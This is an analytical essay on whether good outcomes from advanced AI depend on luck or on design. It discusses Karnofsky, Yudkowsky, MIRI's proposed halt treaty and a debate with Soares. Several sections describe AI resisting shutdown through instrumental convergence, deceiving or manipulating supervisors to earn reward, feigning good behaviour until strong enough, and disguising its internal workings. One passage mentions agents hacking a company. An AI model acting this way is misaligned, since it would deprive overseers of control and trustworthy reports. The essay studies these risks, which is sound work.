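# Favourable outcomes from advanced AI: luck, design and planning from success stories

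## What counts as a favourable outcome, as luck and as a success story

AI safety studies how to keep powerful artificial intelligence from causing disaster. Most of its literature is about how things could go wrong, and a smaller part is about how they could go right. People in the field disagree about what a good outcome requires. Some think humanity will avoid disaster only if researchers, companies and governments design the outcome with great care. Others think the technology, the timing of events or the character of a few people might be favourable enough for a clumsy effort to succeed. The disagreement involves the questions of how much luck can help and whether people make better plans when they imagine success in detail.

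In January, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build AI far more capable than any person, and that almost no one has described what should follow if they succeed. By December 2026 it was still unclear whether they would. In November, the blogger Fernando Borretti mapped ten outcomes in *Possible Futures* (2026). He left open whether developers would build such AI or progress would stall at systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others. He thought existing systems were already dangerous enough that an operator's malicious or merely careless instructions could probably lead to a catastrophe, because AI can assist research in biology.

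### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority. He also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives such a change. It could be able to do the work behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. An AI does not have to be conscious to qualify. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10%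 or more.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. A superintelligence would very likely be transformative, but AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. An AI that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while remaining poor at much else. So people might have transformative AI to help them before they have to deal with a superintelligence. How long they would have it depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky expects a takeoff that is explosive by historical standards, with perhaps only months between the two levels, though he thinks human-level AIs could get a lot of work done in those months. If takeoff were faster than that, people would have to deal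 with superintelligence before they had any safe AI to work with.

An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operators want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the idea in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and called it "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive, not competence. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned AI could misread an instruction, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to a machine. An AI's motives may also differ from what its training rewarded, just as evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making them try to maximise it.

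An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with aims of their own gain lasting power over humanity. Intent alignment in every powerful system would remove most of the risk, but it is hard to ensure that every system is aligned. Suppose a company learns to build powerful AI safely with a tenth more effort. Other developers can skip the extra work, and one unsafe system may be enough to cause a disaster. The careful company may cause the disaster itself if it hurries to stay ahead, but if it waits, someone less careful takes the lead. This is the deployment problem, which is how to keep anyone from releasing disastrous AI once people can build powerful AI, even if safe versions exist. Karnofsky divides it into stopping misaligned AI (AI whose aims are not what its operators want) of roughly human level and keeping AI aligned as it grows beyond that level.

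### Three levels of favourable outcome

The least demanding kind of good outcome is a world without an AI takeover, but such a world could still be bad. Intent alignment makes an AI faithful to its operator, whoever that is. In one branch of Borretti's map, a reliably intent-aligned superintelligence takes over the world on its operator's behalf, and everything after that depends on the operator's character. A more demanding standard therefore also rules out any lasting concentration of power in one person, company or state. The two standards are in some tension, because safety engineers and would-be dictators both want an AI that never disobeys.

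The most demanding level is a flourishing future, one that comes close to the best that people could bring about. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), treats human concentration of power as one way to miss it, and argues that work on flourishing is roughly as high a priority as work on survival. Part of the argument compares how much each could gain. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe, and let F be the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise expected value by (1 − S) × F, and making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by S × (1 − F). With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes, the gains are 0.02 and 0.72, so the second is 36 times the first. With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, the ratio is 9,801.

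These ratios depend heavily on a guess at F, and they compare complete solutions to two problems that nobody knows how to solve completely. MacAskill grants that flourishing is probably the harder of the two to make progress on, so he does not rank it first. Still, the arithmetic shows how much counting survival as success can leave out.

Writers often count it that way. Karnofsky says that his essay covers AI takeover and that there are further risks beyond it. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that altruists who care about the future tend in practice to focus on survival. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for somewhat more in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where humanity must both avoid losing control and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.

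This ambiguity leads to disagreements that are partly about the meaning of words. One reader who replied to *Success without dignity* on the forum LessWrong objected that humans have never had much control over where technology takes them. The reader thought a good future would require a radical change for the better, not just the absence of a catastrophe, and found it far-fetched to expect such a change from luck. Karnofsky and this reader could both be right, because luck might prevent an AI takeover without fixing any long-standing failures of coordination.

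A favourable outcome also has to last. Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI strategy, gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per year. Over a century, that compounds to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A world that gets through its first decade with advanced AI has not secured even the lowest level unless the yearly risk keeps falling.

### Three kinds of luck

Karnofsky puts luck at the centre of his essay without defining it. A workable definition is a favourable factor that nobody brought about for the sake of the good outcome, whether or not chance was involved. Karnofsky imagines AI companies running hostile tests on their own models, largely because they fear lawsuits. If those tests also happened to remove dangerous aims, the world would have been lucky even though the engineers worked hard and deliberately, because they were not doing it to prevent a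 takeover.

Luck may lie in how the technology works. Karnofsky finds it plausible that the alignment problem for roughly human-level AI is "easy, trivial or nonexistent", and also plausible that it is extremely hard. Borretti's map includes a case in which alignment fails but people are fine, because the superintelligence has its own goals, is neither hostile to humans nor careless enough to destroy them, and leaves for another star. Luck may also lie in events. An accident with AI might do little harm and come early enough to alarm governments while they can still act, which is usually called a warning shot. Or luck may lie in people, if the company in the lead at the decisive moment happens to have careful people in charge.

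Luck about the technology is odd because it depends on our ignorance rather than on a chance event. For any given way of building AI, alignment is already either easy or hard. If it turns out to be easy, we call that lucky because the evidence we had beforehand left both possibilities open. Someone who had known the answer all along would see no luck in it.

This matters somewhat in practice, because research cannot change a fixed fact but can discover it. According to Convergence Analysis, the AI company Anthropic has planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases of how hard AI safety is. It aims to develop both techniques that make systems safer and ways to tell how safe they are. The latter would help show which case the company is in. Developers also have some choice, because the fact is fixed only for "any given way of building AI". If they pick a method because it is easier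 to align, they rely less on luck and more on design.

What counts as luck depends on position as well as knowledge. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another cannot. The leading AI company's board can decide how cautious the company is, but for a citizen of a distant country that caution is a matter of luck. Karnofsky's two earlier success stories rely on a leading lab and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices. People inside those two organisations could read the stories as instructions, while almost everyone else can mostly just hope that those choices are made.

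Even afterwards, it may be hard to tell luck from design. *Playing in the dark* draws a comparison with the "Whiz Kids", the American officials who managed the Vietnam War by numbers. The record of their deliberations shows careful reasoning at every step. They managed what they could measure, such as casualties and sorties, and these measures improved while the United States was losing the war. The essay concludes that apparent success is weak evidence of skill. This is a single analogy, and AI developers get some feedback that generals do not. But several years without an AI disaster would be expected if the design were good, if developers were lucky, or if the danger had not yet arrived.

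### Success stories, forecasts, end states and scenarios

A success story is an imagined path from the present to a good outcome, including the steps and conditions it needs. Karnofsky's goes roughly as follows. Human-level AI turns out to take little effort to align, so aligned systems come to outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems then help people find an alignment method that scales, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose standards and monitoring. He admits that it is easy to name ways this could fail. Writing the story down is useful partly because critics can then point to a particular step.

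A forecast, unlike a success story, states what will happen or how probable something is, and events eventually confirm or refute it. A success story can describe an improbable course of events and still be useful if it shows what would need to be true. Forecasting has also worked poorly for AI so far. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, on existential risks, experts and experienced forecasters argued for months without converging on the questions about AI. Planners may wait a long time for a reliable forecast, but a success story doesn't supply the missing probabilities.

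Some writers describe a good outcome without explaining how to reach it. In *What Success Might Look Like*, Richard Juggins describes a morning in the life of Alice, who heads a company that runs a superintelligence. She cannot follow the details of its work. Her assistant Bob, one of billions of copies of the system, spends the night preparing demonstrations that explain whatever affects human beings, and she makes the decisions. AIs from a rival company check Bob's work. A human liaison officer also questions him, because regular human approval and disapproval are supposed to keep the AIs' values from drifting, though the officer has no hope of catching a superintelligence in a lie. A global institution led by humans sets the rules that every powerful AI learns in training.

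Juggins does not try to explain how the world's governments came to agree on that institution. He assumes that people have solved the technical and political problems, and he states that the picture is neither a prediction nor a roadmap. He wants a fixed point for judging whether any given proposal helps. That is a reasonable use, but such a picture does not show what to do first, or which of the assumed solutions is least likely to arrive. One commenter on the essay warned that a proof that begins with "suppose" is worthless if the supposition is false. Another replied that imagining a solution is a way to probe a problem, including whether it has a solution at all.

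MacAskill thinks people know too little to choose an end state, and that committing now to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, let many moral views flourish side by side and make major decisions after reflection. Viatopia is a waypoint, and a success story still has to explain how to reach it.

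The last related concept is the scenario set, a collection of contrasting futures that a planner considers together. Borretti's map, for example, asks six questions, including whether developers reach superintelligence, whether they solve alignment and how many superintelligences there are. The answers lead to futures that range from extinction to a mundane economy in which AI complements human workers. He does not offer the set as a plan. Researchers who build such sets more formally choose a few uncertain features of the world, give each a few possible values and combine them. Three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three degrees of difficulty for alignment make nine scenarios. The number of scenarios grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 features and 15,116,544 combinations, which they used a computer to reduce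 to four.

Convergence Analysis uses "theories of victory" to mean descriptions of how the world avoids existential catastrophe and of the pathways that lead there. It finds far less published work on them than on threats. It says they should be plausible, guide action and keep lowering the risk over time. A planner can test such a pathway, or a success story, against the nine scenarios to see how many it works in. If it works only where alignment is easy and human-level AI is twenty years away, it relies on luck for both, even if its steps are carefully designed.

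## The case that success has to be designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that relying on luck of that kind is close to hopeless. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to. Since he considered survival out of reach, he proposed that people in the field help humanity to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by how much a project improved the odds of survival, however poor they remained.

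Two months later he set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His bar for success is low. He would accept an AI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people, even without proof that it was safe or an exact match with human values. He also thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and he thinks there won't be time to write it.

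### Why Yudkowsky expects failure

He takes two older ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the idea that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If both are right, a superintelligence could kill people without hating them if its goal leaves them out, as nearly every possible goal does.

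Yudkowsky describes two kinds of acceptable AI and thinks both are out of reach. The first would want what people would want on reflection, but he thinks those wants are too complicated to teach at the first attempt. The second would let people correct it, but he thinks this conflicts with instrumental convergence, because an AI with almost any goal, even fetching coffee, has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without seeking one.

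Yudkowsky also argues that ordinary training does not aim at acceptable goals. Developers adjust an AI until its outputs score well, and many different goals can lead to the same good score. The AI might care about people, or about the score, or it might be behaving well only until it is strong enough to stop. In his view, training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a goal that is wrong only in situations that never come up in training causes no errors to correct. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. As a precedent, he cites the gap between human motives and reproductive fitness, which widened once people were intelligent enough to invent contraception.

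Engineers usually get things right by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks they can't do this with alignment, because a sufficiently capable unaligned AI would kill everyone. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but he expects many problems to appear only once systems are capable enough to be dangerous. Until an AI is able to defeat its creators, nobody can observe what it would do with that ability.

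Some invented numbers show how much the lack of a second try could matter. Suppose ten problems first appear at the dangerous level, and developers have an independent 90% chance of handling each. Their chance of handling all ten is only 35%. If failure cost only money, they could try again, and five independent attempts would give them an 88% chance of handling all ten at least once.

More time would help, but Yudkowsky thinks competition will prevent developers from getting it. The chips that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the methods. He guesses that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A developer that keeps its AI weak enough to be safe therefore achieves little, because another developer can still destroy the world. In his recurring example, Facebook's AI laboratory does so six months later. To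 prevent that, the careful developer would need a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example is destroying every AI chip in the world, though he does not advocate this. He argues that any AI capable of such an act would be too powerful to be safe without alignment.

The same pressure was behind a dispute in November 2026. The writer Scott Alexander opposed the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep another plan available, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who openly want to dominate the world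 with AI, because both groups believe they are the good side and so ought to accelerate. Alexander's plan might still be the best one available to a company that cannot stop its rivals.

### Aiming at a small target

The best-known part of the argument is the claim that acceptable goals are rare, but this proves little by itself. The share of goals that are acceptable would equal the chance of success if developers picked a goal at random, but training doesn't work that way. People dial the right ten-digit telephone number nearly every time, despite ten billion possibilities, because they can check each digit. Developers' chance of success therefore depends on whether they get comparable feedback about an AI's goals.

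Yudkowsky argues that training feedback covers only behaviour in safe conditions, and that an AI which behaves well there may have goals that lead to disaster elsewhere. This claim about how training generalises doesn't assume a random draw either, and it would matter even if acceptable goals were fairly common. His main evidence is evolution, which he admits is one data point but gives great weight as the only known case of a process producing general intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because evolution couldn't examine what it was producing, choose the examples or start again when a trait looked dangerous, and developers can do all of these to some extent. Yudkowsky's answer is that they can do them only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, so this part of his argument relies on there being only one try.

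The range of AI motivations that would be safe may also be wider than it looks. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, considers how human-like an AI's motivations have to be for it to be safe. An AI with very alien motivations could be safe enough if it reliably refused to seize power, and developers might find that one disposition easier to instil than all of human values. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that accepts correction is the less hopeless of his two options, but he still expects that disposition to fail when the AI becomes much more capable.

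Much therefore depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that an unprecedented catastrophe will follow if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade. One reader on LessWrong objected that developers might have three years to work with near-human AGIs before these became obviously superintelligent, which would make it far more complicated to say whether a takeover is likely. Developers could use that time to find and fix the problems that appear near human level, perhaps with AI help. The extra time would not help with problems that appear only once an AI expects a takeover to succeed. Nobody knows how many alignment problems are of that sort, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe is justified only if there are many, or if a few of them are very hard.

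### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's measure of dignity comes from the logistic success curve, the S-shaped relation between how favourable a situation is and the probability of success. If x stands for how favourable the situation is, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here x is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). At x = 0 the odds are even, and each one-unit increase in x multiplies them by about 2.72. How much that changes the probability depends on the starting point.

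| Change in x | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −6 | 0.09% | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| −2 to −1 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 6 to 7 | 99.75% | 99.91% | 0.16 |

The same improvement adds about 96 times as much probability at −2 as at −7. Someone who places the world at −2 may therefore think a better safety test is among the most useful things anyone could do, while someone who places it at −7 will think the test nearly pointless, even if they agree about exactly what it would accomplish. The test would also matter little at 6, where success is almost assured. Karnofsky, who chose the title *Success without dignity* in reply to Yudkowsky's phrase, places the world much nearer the middle.

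The same arithmetic applies to luck. Luck worth three units would raise a 12% chance of success to 73%, but it would raise a 0.09% chance only to 1.8%. When the chance of success is very low, improvements also make one another more valuable. Starting from −7 (a 0.09% chance), the first unit adds 0.16 percentage points and the second adds 0.42. A pessimist therefore has reason to care less about any single modest project and more about very large changes, or about many projects that all succeed.

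The formula does not show where the world is on the curve, and nobody has a way to measure x. It is also an assumption that a given project adds the same amount to x everywhere. Someone unsure of the starting point has to average over the possibilities. If they think there is an 80% chance that x is −7 and a 20% chance that it is −1, one more unit adds about 4.7 percentage points to the chance of success, and 97% of this gain comes from the more favourable case. This seems to be a reason to work as if the favourable case were true. Yudkowsky warns against that habit because people who adopt one convenient assumption tend to adopt more.

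Even people who accept Yudkowsky's odds of survival can reject his talk of dignity. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but describes such talk as demotivating and depressing. It proposes playing to your "outs" instead. In card games, these are the cards that could still save a losing player, and a good player prepares to use them. Yudkowsky leaves some room for this, since he thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly went right and people were in a position to use it. But he expects most surprises to be bad, just as an engineer who is fundamentally wrong about rockets doesn't usually find that the rocket lands on target with half the fuel.

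### Designing a halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI. If all the powerful developers held back, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. MIRI has since made such a halt its goal. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It now says the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved alignment.

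Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took this case to the public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, sets out what they think governments would have to design. States would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would first have to report it to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause it. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility where the agency could monitor it. States outside the treaty could not have such clusters.

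The limits on chips and on training support each other, though imperfectly. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴. But they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in only 73 days, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could break that limit fairly quickly. Better methods would also weaken the limits. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI's governance team suggested that catch-up algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing needed to match an existing level of ability, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, if a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its equal could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit a year later.

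This is a reason to restrict research as well as computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to do both while keeping today's safe applications available. The proposal, from MIRI's governance team, allows for a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Critics object that it has no clear way to end the halt. Its defenders reply that the governing body could relax the rules when developers produce credible evidence of safety, and that people who know more should decide the details then. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest judgement to an institution that doesn't exist yet.

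A halt would remove the deadline and the pressure of competition, but whoever built the first dangerous system would still have to get it right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that this would be a terrifying challenge even with unlimited time. Under MIRI's proposal, the political design therefore comes first, and somebody would still have to design the system later or decide never to build it.

### Political luck

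Governments would have to adopt all this. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

It might take an accident to bring about a halt. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development, and argues that a pause may have to come within 6 to 12 months. He rates lobbying the US federal government as one of the most promising approaches only if an incident soon occurs that is about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A halt brought about this way would depend on luck. Jurkovic also recommends persuading the AI companies directly and lobbying the state of California, which can both be done without waiting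 for an accident. Neither would produce the worldwide agreement that MIRI thinks is necessary, but they might buy time for one.

Political will did grow in 2026, through both effort and chance. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Coxon meant to warn people but could hardly have planned on an audience that large. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Yudkowsky had made the lack of a plan one of his closing points in 2022. Later that September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf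 of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions.

Campaigners are trying to create political will deliberately instead of relying on accidents to produce it, which counts as design even when they do it badly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. MIRI launched a public campaign in November with a film it meant to show in cinemas. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone.

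People can also prepare a halt before they have the support to impose one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance team favours building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, which would later lead to an internationally coordinated halt. The treaty's drafters advise against smaller first steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. But if there is no political will yet, building the off switch is probably the better way to prepare for luck. Inspectors and monitored data centres would be useful whenever that will appeared, whereas preparation cannot make alignment easy if it is hard. The case for a halt still relies on luck, but on political luck, which people can do more to influence.

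### The milder case for a plan

A weaker version of the argument does not require Yudkowsky's pessimism. Humanity has to avoid every path to disaster but needs only one path to success. People who work on safety tend to start from a particular disaster they want to prevent. Some work on cybersecurity because someone might steal a model, and others study how AIs reason because developers might not understand them. This work is worthwhile but can still leave large gaps. If researchers learned to give an AI any values they liked, they would still have to choose the values. They could also read an AI's reasoning perfectly and still not know whether a world full of such AIs was safe for people.

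On this view, if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because people followed someone's plan for success, not because they avoided one mistake after another. Luck could still matter a lot, since a plan can work partly because circumstances are favourable. The view is hard to test because, with enough plans in circulation, almost any good outcome will resemble one of them, whether or not that plan did much to bring it about. It is most convincing where many parties have to act together. States, for example, are unlikely to arrive at a shared system of chip inspections by accident. The view is least convincing if human-level AI turns out to be easy to align, since each company might then get through the dangerous period while acting mostly on its own.

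## The case that luck could be enough

Holden Karnofsky thinks companies might get through the dangerous period in roughly that way, without anyone carrying out a good plan. In *Success without dignity* he considers a minimal-dignity future, in which the communities and research fields concerned with AI takeover stay about as small and uninfluential as they were in 2023 and make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10%. He grants that many people will find his account of how this could happen vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic, and that they may be right.

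### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky's claim is modest enough that someone who gave takeover an 85% chance in such a future would still agree with it. He is arguing against people who are nearly certain of doom, and he thinks the burden of proof is on them. A takeover is a fairly specific event, while the assumption that one research field stays small leaves many different futures possible. It would take a strong argument to show that nearly all of them end in takeover.

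That is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 15% and 80%. Some specific events are nearly certain because there is a good argument for them, and Yudkowsky thinks he has one. Confident optimists also have to justify their confidence. According to one reply to the LessWrong post *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, very high confidence is a mistake about anything that isn't exceptionally clear, and the absence of doom is not exceptionally clear.

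Some of Karnofsky's readers objected to the starting point. The reader who doubted that people have ever controlled where technology takes them agreed about the burden of proof but thought the default was weak, citing social media companies, which did little to prevent harm to society, and the food industry, which did little about obesity. On this view, the phrase "avoiding catastrophe by luck" wrongly implies that things go well unless something goes wrong. The examples are fair, but they are stronger evidence against a flourishing future than against avoiding a takeover, because people handled both problems badly but kept the power to address them later.

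Another reader looked at what has happened to other species since humans became powerful. Pigs and chickens fared worst, and some of our close relatives died out. Whales and gorillas nearly went extinct before people began to protect them, raccoons do well by accident, and housecats live comfortably. But we can get almost any answer by choosing which species to compare ourselves to. The reader with the social media example thought that arguments from such starting points settle little, and that the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff matter far more. That seems right, and most of Karnofsky's essay is about those two factors.

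### What early alignment depends on

Karnofsky considers AI that developers first train to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then train with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that human judges approve of. He thinks this is likely to produce a dangerous AI by default, but that it might not, depending on four things.

One factor is how accurate the reinforcement is. If an AI can score higher by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors, training will teach it to do so. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to prevent this. They might break tasks into parts that people can check, or have AIs critique one another's work. Karnofsky can imagine fairly moderate spending on such methods making the feedback highly accurate.

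Luck could also lie in how naturally the intended behaviour generalises. An AI that does well in training may have learned to do what its supervisor wants, or whatever earns the reward. Yudkowsky makes the same observation and expects the worse result. Karnofsky thinks pretraining might help, because a model that has read so much human writing probably has a good grasp of what people mean by a request. It would also understand how to fool a supervisor, but even basic audits may make this hard enough for a roughly human-level AI that training favours honest work.

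It also matters whether people supervise the steps or only reward the outcome. If an AI spends a month trying to make money and its developers reward it according to the final balance, they may well be rewarding fraud. If they instead approve or reject each step, the AI could still learn to do what people mistakenly think they want, but it gets less practice in deceiving them. Karnofsky expects developers to be tempted to reward outcomes, because that seems likely to produce more capable systems.

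The last is whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals and become a "maximiser", a system that increases some quantity as much as it can. Karnofsky considers this unresolved, and says only that current methods are not clearly set up to produce maximisers.

In 2023 the most direct route to transformative AI looked fairly good on all four counts. The best models relied on a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. Karnofsky could imagine such models becoming transformative with greater scale, longer memory, the ability to handle images as well as text, and a way to delegate tasks to copies of themselves. He guessed that the real route would be worse than this, with more training that rewarded outcomes, but thought developers might still end up with human-level systems that had no ambitious goals of their own.

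Karnofsky also lists some basic countermeasures that would need luck but no new insight. Developers could train AIs to look for dangers in other AIs, test their models with deliberately hostile inputs, and use information about a model's internal workings in training. Training on that information could teach a model to disguise its internal workings, but he hopes this would be too hard for an AI of roughly human level. He expects all these measures to work less well on more capable systems, so at best they would get people safely through the early period.

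### The exchange with Nate Soares

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks even very gentle training would probably produce a dangerous AI if it produced a useful one. Karnofsky (2023) summarised a long exchange between them in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares broadly endorsed the summary.

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursues things that are useful for almost any goal (such as resources, or not being switched off), and does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts like releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that developers who push for ever more creative work and mostly reward outcomes will probably get such an AI. They disagreed about whether milder training could produce an AI that was both safe and able to make real progress in alignment research.

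Karnofsky proposed a thought experiment deliberately favourable to safety. In it, a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has learned from prediction alone how to do a top alignment researcher's work. Its developers add only about ten rounds of reinforcement learning, to get it to act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. Alice wouldn't release a bioweapon, so both men accept that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe. If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that developers using more realistic methods might get lucky. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think they needed a large advance in technique.

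Soares expects the method to fail. At the frontier of research, Alice has no plan to follow. She gets further by asking what she is trying to achieve, gaining knowledge and options that might help later, and removing obstacles. A model has to learn these habits to predict her, and it easily can, because people do such things all the time. Her restraint is harder to learn. She doesn't murder people to fund her research, but a prudent villain in her position wouldn't either, so her behaviour is consistent with either decency or prudence.

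The difference matters once the model works on problems unlike any it has seen. If it has learned the useful habits slightly wrong, it stops making progress, notices and corrects itself, but nothing similar corrects it if it has learned the restraint slightly wrong. It may also reflect on its goals, as researchers do, and come to want something that nobody intended. Soares was therefore about 85% confident that the AI would be either too shallow to help or dangerous. Karnofsky thought that someone who had considered the matter in far more detail than he had might reasonably be perhaps 70% confident.

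Karnofsky doubts two steps. He thinks a realistic amount of training may be enough to make an AI avoid egregious acts, a much lower standard than sharing human values. He also thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being rather stupid in other ways and without reconsidering its goals. Neither man had much evidence. Soares got his confidence from a game he played against himself, proposing ways the AI could go wrong and checking whether plausible training data would have prevented them. Karnofsky relied on his own sense of how creative work happens, and on machine learning researchers who he believed had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it.

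Karnofsky and Soares tried to find an observation that would change one of their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did substantial alignment research while still seeming silly in important ways. Karnofsky himself would move towards Soares's view if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, because he considers a lot of human alignment research obviously hopeless, so the two could read the same papers and each think they supported his own view.

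A reviewer who later posted under the exchange raised another problem with imitating Alice. Plenty of people would abuse unlimited power, so even a very accurate imitation of a person may be unsafe, and there might be no lower level of accuracy that is harmless but still good enough for research. The reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case. Karnofsky came to think Soares's argument described a plausible way for alignment to be extremely hard even when the training looks benign. But he had expected to meet an argument about that strong, so he wasn't sure it had changed his estimate of the danger.

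### If aligned AIs outnumber the rest

Even if the early luck holds and some company has safe AI of about human level, the deployment problem remains. Karnofsky argues that if aligning such AIs takes few resources, aligned ones will soon far outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned AIs can do alignment research, investigate dangers and watch for rogue systems. They can also help people build more powerful AI, which makes the problem worse. But safety research doesn't have to keep up with AI progress forever, because one big success might be enough.

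He describes three. The AIs might help find an alignment method that is cheap, works on much more capable systems and becomes widely used. They might decisively demonstrate the danger and help persuade governments to impose standards and monitoring. Or they might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, and people can contain even extremely capable AI. After any of these, aligned AIs and humans could use their greater numbers to keep misaligned systems rare.

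Karnofsky compared this to the rule of law in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Criminals ignore constraints that bind the police, but the police mostly win because they have more resources. He expects the good side to win if it has 90% of the resources. Rob Wiblin, the host, replied that the outcome might instead depend on the most reckless company at the frontier, or on a weapon that favours attackers, such as an engineered disease.

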